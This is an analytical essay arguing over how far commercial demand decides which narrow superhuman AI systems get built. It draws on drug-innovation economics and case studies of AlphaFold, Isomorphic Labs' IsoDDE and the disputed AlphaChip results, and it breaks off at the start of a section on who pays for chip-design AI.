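# Commercial Demand and Which Narrow Superhuman AI Systems Get Built

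## Why paying customers might decide which specialised AI gets built

Commercial demand for an AI capability is the money that buyers and investors will put up for it because they expect a private return. Some AI systems now outperform the best human experts at one kind of work, and many of them exist because a company expected to profit. One claim is that paying customers largely determine which of these systems get built. If so, drug companies, chip makers, trading firms and advertisers would get them, while diplomats, treaty inspectors and mediators would mostly go without.

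A narrow AI system is one that developers build or train for a single domain, such as AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A general model serves many domains. Anthropic's large language model Claude, for example, writes software, summarises contracts and answers medical questions. The boundary is blurred, because a general model that a developer trains further on one domain's data also counts as narrow. Superhuman means better than the best human experts on a stated measure of a stated task. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go, measured by games won. In 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, three games to nil. The measure matters because a system can react to a price change faster than any human trader and still choose worse investments.

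The argument starts with cost. A system for one domain needs data from that domain, computing power to train on the data, and people who know the field well enough to recognise a good answer. Firms pay for these when they expect to get the money back by selling the system, selling what it produces or using it to run their own business better. But developers cannot charge for much of the benefit of cooperation. If a monitoring tool gives two governments enough confidence to sign an arms treaty, everyone within range of the weapons is safer, but the toolmaker cannot charge them all. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because one person's use of it does not diminish it and nobody can easily exclude people who do not pay. Investors therefore put less into tools for cooperation than the benefits would justify, and fewer of the tools get built.

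There are exceptions. Governments use taxes to buy public goods such as national defence, although no authority can tax everyone who benefits from a treaty between states. Some cooperation also has obvious customers. For example, two companies in a contract dispute may each pay to settle it sooner.

### The investment rule

A simple rule makes the argument more precise. A firm builds a system if

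p × a × V > C

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, V is its total value to society if it does, and C is its cost. The capturable share, a, is the share of V that the builder can collect as revenue, which economists usually discuss as "appropriability". The left-hand side is the revenue the firm can expect on average. The rule ignores running costs and assumes that the firm does not mind risk, so real firms will be somewhat more cautious than it implies.

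Suppose two hypothetical projects each cost $100 million, have a 0.2 chance of success (p), and would be worth $10 billion to society if they succeeded (V). The first is a design tool that companies license, and its builder can collect a fifth of the value (a = 0.2). Expected revenue is 0.2 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $400 million, so the firm builds it. The second is a tool that helps rival states check each other's promises, and its builder can collect only half a percent of the value, through a few government contracts (a = 0.005). Expected revenue is $10 million, far below the cost, so no firm builds it. Yet the expected value to society, p × V, is $2 billion in both cases, twenty times the cost.

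With these numbers the break-even share is 5 percent. A project that falls short of break-even can still go ahead if its costs fall. If a general model could already do most of the checking and a firm needed only $5 million to adapt it, the same $10 million of expected revenue would be enough. Better general models should therefore weaken the claim over time, at least for tasks where adapting them is cheap.

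The capturable share can also exceed 1. A trading firm's new system might earn $500 million, but largely at the expense of slower traders, so society gains much less than the firm does. A firm in such a market can have good reason to build a system that costs more than it is worth to society.

### Evidence from new drugs

Some of the best evidence on whether firms follow the market in this way comes from medicines. Comparing the size of drug markets with the number of new drugs would prove little, because a good drug also creates a large market. *Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) avoids this problem by using the ageing of the American population, which drug companies did not cause. The baby-boom generation was young in the 1970s and middle-aged by the 1990s.

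The researchers used a household survey from 1996 to 1998 to calculate how much people of each age spent on each of 33 categories of drug. They then calculated the potential market for each category in each five-year period from 1970 to 2000, holding that spending pattern fixed and letting only the income of each age group change. They compared these markets with the drugs approved by the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. When the potential market for a category grew by 1 percent, approvals of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 percent. The response was similar for the 442 drugs whose active ingredient was new to the American market.

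The response of 4 to 1 looks so large because it compares new drugs with the potential market rather than with actual sales. Using a separate survey of doctors, Acemoglu and Linn found that when demographic change raised a category's potential market by 1 percent, actual use rose by about 4 percent, perhaps partly because newer and better drugs attracted more patients. By that estimate, the number of new drugs rises roughly in proportion to actual use.

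They also checked whether medical need could explain the pattern. For each category, they added up the years of life that Americans lost to the relevant diseases before age 65. Including this figure barely changed the estimated effect of market size. Neither the years lost nor federal research funding had a statistically significant effect. Research followed the ability to pay, with no detectable response to need, which is close to the pattern that the claim about AI depends on.

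The estimate concerns the mix of new drugs much more than the total, and the mix is what matters for which AI systems exist. When Acemoglu and Linn dropped the controls for changes common to all drug categories in a given period, the response fell from about 4 to 0.22, though other trends over those decades may account for part of the fall. The estimate for non-generic drugs lost its statistical significance when they either gave every category equal weight or left out antibiotics. They also found no significant link between the size of American markets and pharmaceutical patents, which they called a puzzle.

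A later study, *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015), found a weaker response. It estimated an elasticity of 0.23, meaning that a market 10 percent larger would bring about 2.3 percent more new drugs. According to a 2014 draft, the researchers took sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007, estimated each drug's lifetime revenue, and counted the drugs with new active ingredients in each class. Because new drugs also create sales, they used only the part of revenue that could be predicted from population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases. Their estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.32 depending on the method, and 0.23 is an average across classes of drug.

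They argue that the number should be well below 1 because more products in a market mean more competition and thinner margins, and because companies may already have made the easier discoveries. They calculate that a market must offer an additional $2.5 billion in revenue, on average, to produce one more drug. That roughly fits the investment rule. They put the cost of developing a drug at $800 million to $1 billion, and if making and selling it takes about half of revenue, the company needs $1.6 billion to $2 billion in revenue to break even.

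Dubois and colleagues overstate how far their estimate is from the earlier figure of 4 when they call the difference more than an order of magnitude. The earlier study measures potential markets, while theirs measures expected revenue. Converted to actual market size, the earlier figure is closer to 1, compared with their 0.23. The difference is still large. If a market doubles, an estimate of 1 implies twice as many new drugs, while 0.23 implies about 17 percent more.

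For tools of cooperation, the gap between the two numbers could matter a great deal. In the invented example, the verification tool earns one fortieth of what the design tool earns. A proportional response would mean one fortieth as many products of that kind, while an elasticity of 0.23 would mean a little over 40 percent as many. Neither study observed differences nearly that large, so this calculation is not a forecast. But it suggests that investors could follow the market and still leave only a moderate shortage of cooperative tools. Medicines are also an unusual product, with strong patents and a regulator that controls entry, and Acemoglu and Linn warn that a single industry may not be representative.

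### Demand and scientific opportunity

The idea that demand steers invention is older than either study. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that inventors are flexible and apply their knowledge to whatever pays. His main evidence came from patents on machinery and other capital goods. Industries attracted these patents in almost exact proportion to their investment, which accounted for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in patents between industries.

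Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the test on a wider range of industries. Four students read the patents of 443 large American corporations and sorted them by the industry that would use each invention, across 245 branches of manufacturing. Investment in the industry using the inventions accounted for about 54 percent of the variation in capital-goods patents. For inventions in industrial materials, the measures of demand accounted for only 15 to 20 percent. Demand still mattered, but less than Schmookler had found, and Scherer concluded that differences in technological opportunity significantly affected where inventions came from.

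The best-known objection to the demand theory is in Mowery and Rosenberg's *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979), which reviewed studies that politicians and economists were citing as proof that market demand drives innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg judged the findings seriously flawed and in many cases invalid. Most of the studies defined "demand factors" so loosely that the term included influences that had little to do with demand as economists define it. The studies also tended to leave out basic research, without which many of the innovations would have been impossible. Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that demand is necessary for innovation but denied that it is sufficient. They wanted equal attention to the supply side, meaning what science and technology make possible at a given time.

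Rosenberg had made the same point against Schmookler in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974), arguing that inventions are not equally possible in every industry. Schmookler's theory assumed in effect that, given the state of science, they are available at the same price in all industries. For example, people would have paid a great deal for a cure for tuberculosis for centuries before anyone knew how to make one.

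In *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson (1959) had already sketched an account that combines demand and opportunity. Inventors pursue profit, and the state of scientific knowledge affects an invention's profitability by changing its cost. In the investment rule, demand affects a and V, and opportunity affects p and C. The profitable design tool from the example would also go unbuilt if its chance of success fell below 0.05, however eager its customers were. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Linn's theoretical model, research on a type of drug depends on the profit its market offers multiplied by how productive research in that area is.

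This makes the claim about AI hard to test. If no superhuman system exists for diplomacy, the reason may be that nobody would pay for one, that nobody knows how to train one, or both. Acemoglu and Linn compared each category of drug with itself over time, which removed lasting differences in scientific difficulty between categories. Comparing AI for drug design with AI for diplomacy at a single moment can't remove those differences. It can show that the pattern fits the claim, but separating low demand from technical difficulty requires details about each case, such as whether a well-funded team tried and failed.

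### The argument applied to AI

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, make a moderate version of the claim in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025). They expect market forces to deliver most valuable applications "not too long after they become viable", and they find it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades. But they argue that the market has gaps and takes time to work. Money and talent are pouring into AI because there are more opportunities than people to take them, so some opportunities have to wait.

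Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think deliberate effort might bring the most obviously profitable applications forward by only a few weeks or months. The gain might be many months or even years for applications that have weaker commercial incentives, are harder to picture in advance or face some separate obstacle. An application's feasibility date is when the underlying technology would first allow someone to build it, and its investment delay is the time from then until it arrives in usable form. On this view, weak demand lengthens the investment delay but does not make it permanent. A delay of a year or two may matter more in AI than in most industries, because what the technology can do may change greatly in that time and the delay may affect whether protective tools arrive before the dangers they address.

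This claim is weaker than the claim that paying customers decide which systems exist, and I think it is easier to defend.

 It also fits the drug studies, in which smaller markets attracted fewer products without attracting none.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose deliberately speeding up the helpful tools. This is called differential development, which means advancing technology that reduces risk relative to technology that increases it. One objection is that a donor who funds an application may only displace work that the market would have paid for anyway. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) accept that this can happen, but they note that the market might take a year or two to adjust, and they advise choosing applications that it rewards poorly.

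The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes a related argument in the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, its collection of proposed AI projects. IFP argues that many benefits of AI may come late or never under existing commercial incentives, either because an application would create a public good or because the research is risky and needs a large upfront investment. Its examples are AI that automatically repeats scientific studies to check their results, research into treatments that nobody can patent, and basic neuroscience with no immediate commercial use. These examples come from science and medicine, so they support the general point about public goods more than the specific one about cooperation. IFP also expects the fastest progress where training data is plentiful, as in protein design, or where there are few real-world bottlenecks, which explains progress by opportunity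 rather than demand.

Both organisations offer reasoning and examples, but neither counts the existing systems or the money spent on them. Eight domains allow a rough check: drug design, chip design, financial trading, advertising, diplomacy, treaty verification, mediation and weather forecasting. The first four have rich customers. The next three need coordination-relevant capabilities, which help parties reach, check or keep agreements. Governments have long paid for weather forecasts as a public good, so this domain helps separate the effect of private customers from the effect of money in general. Some of the commercial systems may also bring hazard-adjacent capabilities, which firms build for ordinary use but which make large-scale harm easier or speed up risky AI development.

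The same questions apply in every domain. Who paid for the system, how much did they spend, and did they expect a private return? What did the builders make, and is it a narrow system or an adapted general model? How does it compare with human experts, and on what measure? What harm does it make easier, or how does it help people cooperate?

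## Drug design

Drug companies have good reason to pay for specialised AI. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that developing a medicine can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, so even a modest saving would be valuable. Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company Alphabet set up in London in 2021, raised $7.7 billion from investors between March 2025 and November 2026 to design drugs with AI. But the company grew out of AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind built before it had any drug customer.

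### AlphaFold 2 and its public data

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding this shape by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional positions of the protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence.

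DeepMind's paper *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes two earlier approaches to predicting protein structure. One simulated the physics of folding, but the calculations became unmanageable even for proteins of moderate size. The other compared a protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. Both approaches fell far short of the accuracy of experiments.

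AlphaFold 2 builds on the evolutionary approach. Its neural network processes a table of related sequences and a map of the relative positions of each pair of amino acids, using each to improve the other. It then converts the result into coordinates and runs them through the network several more times to refine them. DeepMind trained the network on proteins with known structures, adjusting it to shrink the gap between its predictions and the real shapes.

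Those known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that the American government has supported since 1971. According to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models*, the archive held more than 227,000 experimental structures in 2024, and the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy fund its US centre. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, a paper on the archive's European branch, gives an estimate of about $19 billion for repeating the experiments behind the archive, and states that AlphaFold would have been impossible without these structures.

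Scientists also created a trustworthy test of protein structure prediction. Every two years since 1994, research groups have competed in CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) to predict structures that experimenters have found but not yet released, or are still working out. Entrants typically get three weeks per protein, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. They don't know the answers, and the assessors don't know whose predictions they are judging.

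CASP's main score is the GDT_TS. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and calculate the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of its true position. They repeat the calculation at 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and average the four results. A prediction with 62 percent of these atoms within 1 ångström, 90 percent within 2 and all within 4 would score (62 + 90 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 88.

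*Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold 2 averaged 88 across 96 targets in the 2020 contest. Its typical error was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of the bond between two carbon atoms. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that DeepMind scored two to three times as high as the runner-up, depending on the type of target, on a ranking based on how far each group stood above the average entrant. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to assess the contest, write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that they often found AlphaFold 2's predictions almost impossible to tell apart from experimental structures.

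This is a clear case of superhuman performance on a stated measure. Nobody can work out a protein's shape by reading its sequence, so the fair comparison is with experts using the best software they had, and DeepMind beat them. DeepMind then published the method and released the code and a large database of predicted structures for free. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs both DeepMind and Isomorphic, and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

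### What Isomorphic's engine adds

Alphabet created Isomorphic to make a business out of AlphaFold (Bloomberg, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design*, 2026). To design a drug, a chemist needs to know not only a protein's shape but also where a candidate molecule could bind to it, in what position and how tightly. A molecule that binds tightly can often work at a lower dose. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic released in 2024, provided some of the information chemists need by predicting how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

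In February 2026 Isomorphic announced a private successor, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. It predicts how small molecules and antibodies attach to proteins, estimates how strongly molecules bind, and finds pockets on a protein's surface where a drug might fit. The standard way to estimate binding strength, free-energy perturbation, simulates the physics of replacing one molecule with a slightly different one. It takes a lot of computing and normally starts from an experimental structure, which IsoDDE doesn't need.

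The trade article *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* gives these results from the company's technical report:

| Task | Measure | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a small molecule on a protein, in the cases least like the training data | Success rate | 50% | 23.3% (AlphaFold 3) |
| Predicting how an antibody attaches to its target, 334 new cases | Share predicted with high accuracy | 39% | 17% (AlphaFold 3); 2% (Boltz-2, an open model) |
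| Estimating binding strength, FEP+ 4 benchmark | Correlation with laboratory values | 0.85 | 0.78 (physics simulation) |
| Estimating binding strength, OpenFE benchmark | Correlation with laboratory values | 0.73 | 0.72 (physics simulation) |
| Estimating binding strength, CASP16 task | Correlation with laboratory values | 0.75 | 0.65 (next best method) |
| Finding pockets from the sequence alone | Precision and recall combined, maximum 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 (P2Rank, an open tool) |

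The first row matters most for new medicines because drug designers often want to target a protein that nobody has targeted before, and earlier models do best on molecules and proteins that resemble their training data. IsoDDE doubled the success rate on the hardest cases but still failed on half of them. Its advantage over physics simulation is clear on one benchmark and negligible on the other. Pockets that open only when a molecule binds remain difficult, and IsoDDE scored 0.17 on these, compared with 0.10 for P2Rank.

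Given only the sequence of cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins, IsoDDE's pocket finder located two sites where a drug can attach. Drug designers had known of one main site for about 15 years, and experimenters recently discovered the second, which is hidden.

These results are weaker evidence than AlphaFold 2's victory. Isomorphic ran the tests itself on a system that outsiders cannot examine, and it published its CASP16 figure more than a year after that contest, when the answers were no longer secret. Independent scientists were still impressed. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called the system "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that outsiders know nothing of the details (*‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Scientific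 American, first published by *Nature*).

The benchmarks compare IsoDDE with other software, so they don't measure whether it designs better medicines than experienced chemists do. Few AI-designed drugs have reached human trials. Bilodeau reports that they have tended to do better than traditional drugs in the first phase, which mainly tests safety, but may lose that advantage in later phases. Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. As of November 2026, no regulator had approved an AI-designed drug.

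### The money

Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in March 2025 in its first round from outside investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). It raised another $2.1 billion in May 2026, with new investors that included state-backed funds from Abu Dhabi and Singapore (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). A third round, led by the venture firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, raised $5 billion in November 2026, and investors offered more than the company accepted (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Bloomberg had reported beforehand that this round would value the company at about $50 billion.

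Customers have supplied very little of Isomorphic Labs' funding so far. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) gives the upfront payments in the company's first two partnerships as $45 million from Eli Lilly and $37.5 million from Novartis. Together they equal about 1 percent of what investors have put in. Much larger payments depend on research milestones, and Johnson & Johnson and MSD have since signed up too, but investors are mostly paying for demand they expect in future.

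The investors are also betting that AI will make drugs much cheaper to develop. $7.7 billion would pay for about three drugs at the $2.6 billion each that Bilodeau cites, or eight to ten at the lower cost that Dubois and colleagues assumed. Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*, reports that Hassabis wants a platform that can produce "hundreds of drugs a year". In terms of the investment rule, the investors expect AI to lower C, raise p, or both.

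None of the company's drug candidates had entered clinical trials when it announced the November round. Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, told Fortune (2025) in July 2025 that human trials were finally near. In January 2026 Hassabis expected the first trials by the end of the year, but in November he declined to give Bloomberg an updated date. He said regulatory filings were on track and the company had more than 20 drug programmes under way.

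One investor is the UK government, whose Sovereign AI Fund invested in May and again in November. The fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a company and does not disclose individual sums, according to the UK Government's *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*. An investment of that size would be less than 1 percent of the May round. The fund operates as a venture capital fund to help British AI companies grow, so its stake is weak evidence of whether the state will pay for medicines that the market neglects.

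Isomorphic raised an unusually large amount of money before testing a drug in people. Insilico Medicine, one of its best-known rivals, has already taken a drug for lung scarring through a small mid-stage trial. Insilico also has partnerships with large drug companies, including one with Takeda potentially worth about $600 million. Another competitor, Boltz, is a non-profit company that grew out of work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its open model Boltz-2 could estimate binding strength before Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, although IsoDDE does so more accurately according to Isomorphic's figures.

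### What demand explains and what it does not

Demand from drug companies explains little about the original breakthrough. No drug company had ordered AlphaFold 2, and DeepMind gave the result away, although Alphabet paid DeepMind's researchers and may well have hoped for an eventual return. Public money had already paid for many of the protein structures AlphaFold 2 was trained on, and for the archive that held them. The $19 billion cost of replacing the archive's structures is about two and a half times everything Isomorphic has raised. A company that had to create that data first would have faced a far higher C, and probably would not have tried.

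Protein structure prediction fits Mowery and Rosenberg's objection to demand theories. Drug companies had wanted to know the shapes of proteins for decades, but by 2020 the supply of known structures and genetic sequences had grown and methods for learning from them had improved. A public contest with an objective score also let a newcomer like DeepMind show that its method worked.

Demand explains the next stage much better. AlphaFold 2 was free for anyone to use, including companies. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and trained model about six months after the paper, but restricted the trained model to academic, non-commercial use. Isomorphic keeps IsoDDE entirely to itself and has no plans to publish how it works. The systems became less open as they became more useful for making drugs. A company that published its methods would help its rivals and capture less of the value itself.

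It is less clear whether commercial money bought something that public science could not have produced. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to gain access to drug companies' private structural data, and that outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. Gabriele Corso, who leads Boltz, doubts that private data was essential, because Boltz is still finding many ways to improve with public data. If Corso is right, Isomorphic's investors have bought a lead of perhaps a year or two over open science. That would fit the weaker claim that demand affects when a system gets built more than whether it gets built.

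Customers also affect which diseases get attention. Isomorphic's named programmes are in cancer and immune disorders. In November 2026 MSD (Merck in the United States) agreed to combine its data with Isomorphic's engine for cancer research (Robinson 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*). Health systems spend more on cancer drugs than on any other kind. But cancer also kills around 10 million people a year, and biologists have identified many proteins for cancer drugs to attack, so medical need and scientific opportunity favour cancer research too. Diseases of the poor are a better test of how much customers' money affects which drugs get developed.

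### Malaria and tuberculosis

Tuberculosis killed about 1.2 million people in 2024 and malaria about 600,000, according to the World Health Organization. Most of them lived in poor countries. The only licensed tuberculosis vaccine dates from 1921 and protects adults poorly. Two malaria vaccines are now in use, but their protection is partial and fades. IFP cites a list by the global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen of medical technologies that would together save around 3.6 million lives a year. The list includes malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults. IFP considers each technology achievable but expects none within five years by default.

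Two vaccines from the British company GSK show how commercial demand influences which products a company pursues. GSK developed a tuberculosis vaccine, M72/AS01E, which prevented about half of active cases among already infected adults in a mid-stage trial. In 2020 GSK licensed it to a non-profit institute belonging to the Gates Foundation, and the foundation and the charity Wellcome later committed about $550 million to the final trial. Meanwhile GSK kept selling its shingles vaccine, Shingrix, which contains the same ingredient for strengthening the immune response. It sold Shingrix mainly in rich countries and earned more than £3 billion a year from it.

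The company kept Shingrix, whose buyers could pay, and handed off M72/AS01E, a tuberculosis vaccine that uses closely related technology but is for people who mostly could not pay. The comparison is imperfect because Shingrix, which prevents about 90 percent of shingles cases, was the better product as well as the more profitable one. But tuberculosis kills far more people than shingles does, and M72/AS01E still needed charitable money to reach its final trial, as one would expect from Acemoglu and Linn's results.

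A company can easily refuse a dose of these vaccines to someone who does not pay, although IFP describes them as public goods. Charging each beneficiary of a treaty-monitoring tool would be much harder. A vaccine's developer can capture only a small share of its value, mainly because the people at risk have little money. Donors can therefore change the incentive by buying the vaccine for them, and some have promised to do so before a vaccine exists.

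AI could help with neglected diseases by making research cheap enough for a small market or a modest grant to support. AlphaFold has already made some of this research cheaper. Researchers at the University of Oxford used it to help work out the structure of a malaria protein that a vaccine could target. They could do this because DeepMind had made AlphaFold free. Such researchers can't use a private drug-design engine unless its owner shares it or a donor pays for access. AI that designs molecules is also less directly useful for vaccines than for drugs, because a vaccine has to provoke lasting immunity in people, which researchers can confirm only through long and expensive trials.

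### The danger of misuse

AI systems built for drug design can also help people cause harm, because knowledge of how molecules affect the body has harmful uses as well as medical ones. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and co-authors reported that an AI model for drug discovery could also propose highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Similarly, a system that helps design useful proteins may also help design toxic ones.

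In a 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine judged that AI tools for biology could already help design relatively simple things such as toxins. But it judged that none could design a new virus from scratch, partly because suitable training data did not exist. It also stressed that a computer design is harmless until somebody makes it, which still takes materials and laboratory skill. Later that year, researchers at Stanford University and the non-profit Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They started from a known virus, so the result does not contradict the committee's assessment, but it suggests that the assessment could soon be out of date.

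IFP is more worried about biology than about computer security, where defenders can use the same AI as attackers and install their fixes quickly. Vaccines and better air disinfection take much longer to deploy than a severe pandemic takes to spread. IFP therefore wants to limit access to some biological capabilities as well as speed up defences. It favours having DNA synthesis companies check both their customers and the sequences they order.

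Commercial secrecy may reduce the danger somewhat. Isomorphic knows who uses IsoDDE, whereas anyone can download Boltz-2, and nobody can recall an open model after its release. Secrecy also keeps IsoDDE from researchers working on malaria. It does not protect against systems that come from universities and non-profits, as the AI-written viruses did, so weak commercial demand would not have prevented that capability.

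## Chip design

A modern chip contains billions of components, and engineers rely on specialised software called electronic design automation (EDA) to arrange them. Companies sold this software long before they added machine learning to it. Customers therefore already pay for AI that designs chips, whereas investors still supply most of the money for AI that designs drugs. Chip design also brings an unusual danger, because better chips could speed up AI development.

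### Arranging blocks on a chip

Engineers first write code that describes what a chip should do. Software turns the code into a netlist, which lists the chip's components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, tiny circuits that each perform a simple piece of logic. The rest are macros, much larger blocks such as memory. Placement means deciding where each component goes on the chip. A poor placement needs longer wires, which slow signals and waste power, and can leave some areas too crowded for the wires to fit.

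Placement suits machine learning because software can score any layout on wire length, power and timing (whether signals arrive before the chip's clock next ticks). But *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) reports that industry software can take many hours to evaluate one design, while a learning system needs hundreds of thousands of examples. The researchers used quick estimates instead. They estimated a connection's length by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle that encloses all the components it joins. If a connection joins components at grid positions (2, 3), (7, 4) and (5, 9), the rectangle is 5 wide and 6 high, so the estimate is about 11.

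### How AlphaChip learned placement

Mirhoseini and Goldie worked at Google, which designs its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Their system, which Google later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning. It tries many layouts, receives a score for each, and gradually comes to favour the choices that led to high scores. Each attempt goes as follows:

1. Software divides the chip's surface into a grid and groups millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters.
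2. AlphaChip places the macros one at a time, largest first. For each macro, a neural network looks at the netlist and the layout so far, and gives every grid square a probability. A filter rules out squares that would become too crowded.
3. A simpler method then places the clusters of standard cells. It treats connections as springs that pull connected components together.
4. AlphaChip receives one reward for the whole layout, equal to −(wire length) − λ × (congestion). Congestion is the crowding of wires in the busiest tenth of the grid, and λ, which was 0.01 in the 2020 experiments, sets how much it counts.
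5. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make choices that earned high rewards more likely next time.

AlphaChip's developers can also train it on other chips first, which they call pre-training. After pre-training on 20 blocks from Google's TPUs, it could place an unfamiliar block in less than a second, and a few more hours of training on that block improved the result. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that took human experts several weeks with existing tools.

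Google's engineers used 10 of AlphaChip's layouts in one version of the TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Google was able to release the code for free in 2022 because it profits from AlphaChip by using better chips, not by selling the software.

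### Does it beat human designers?

Google DeepMind calls AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman", but other researchers have disputed this for years. In 2022 a second team at Google claimed that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, did better when properly implemented. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements, but sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Google declined to publish the study after an internal committee judged that the experiments did not support its conclusions. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, then tested AlphaChip on public designs and found that both annealing and human experts did better.

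*Nature* investigated the AlphaChip paper, which it had published in 2021, and let it stand, adding an addendum in September 2024. Two months later, Igor Markov, a co-author of the unpublished Google study, accused the AlphaChip team of cherry-picking and misreporting.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, denied any misconduct and rejected the San Diego tests. The testers had skipped pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to judging AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game of Go. The testers also used about a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, stopped some training runs too early, and tested on chip designs made for older manufacturing technologies.

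Goldie and colleagues also described a blind test that Google ran on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts without knowing who or what had made them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. This is the best evidence that AlphaChip is superhuman, but outsiders can't repeat the test, because the blocks are secret and the software licences forbid public comparisons.

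In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which they revised in late 2025, the San Diego team answered most of the objections. They used Google's pre-trained model, gathered experience with 256 processes instead of 26, trained for twice as long as recommended, and added designs for a newer, 7-nanometre technology. On the one block Google has made public, their runs scored better than Google's published reference, which suggests they were using AlphaChip correctly.

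They then compared layouts of three open designs in three manufacturing technologies. In all nine cases, the human experts' layouts had better total timing than those of the pre-trained AlphaChip. They also needed less wire in seven. The results for one large processor design, BlackParrot, at 7 nanometres were:

| Method | Wire length | Total timing shortfall | Time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
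| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours, 8 GPUs and 576 CPU threads |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours, 80 CPU threads |
| Cadence's commercial program | 6.1 m | 240 ns | 39 minutes, 8 CPU threads |
| Human experts | 6.5 m | 357 ns | Under 12 hours |

The timing shortfall adds up how late signals arrive across the chip, so a smaller number is better. Goldie and colleagues had objected that newer commercial programs might have borrowed from AlphaChip, so Cheng and colleagues also ran a 2019 version of Cadence's program on one of the smaller designs. Its layout used 13 percent less wire than AlphaChip's, but had worse timing.

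Part of the problem may be the quick score that AlphaChip learns from. Cheng and colleagues found that the score's correlation was 0.40 with final wire length and only 0.09 with total timing, where 1 is perfect agreement. Goldie and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this criticism that such training scores are often only weakly related to the real goal. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, also blame the scoring. They trained a system on 50 finished layouts of a single design to infer what experts value. It matched the experts on that design, but one version became much less accurate at recognising their choices on a very different design.

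Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company based on this line of research, Markov had a senior job at the EDA company Synopsys, and Cheng and Kahng developed one of the programs that AlphaChip claimed to beat. Google's engineers kept choosing AlphaChip's layouts for expensive chips, so it is probably useful to them. But the claim that it is superhuman depends on private tests, and the best public tests contradict it. Cadence's program has a better claim to being superhuman at reducing wire length, since it used less wire than the experts in all nine cases, but the experts had better total timing in seven of them.

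### Who pays for AI in chip design

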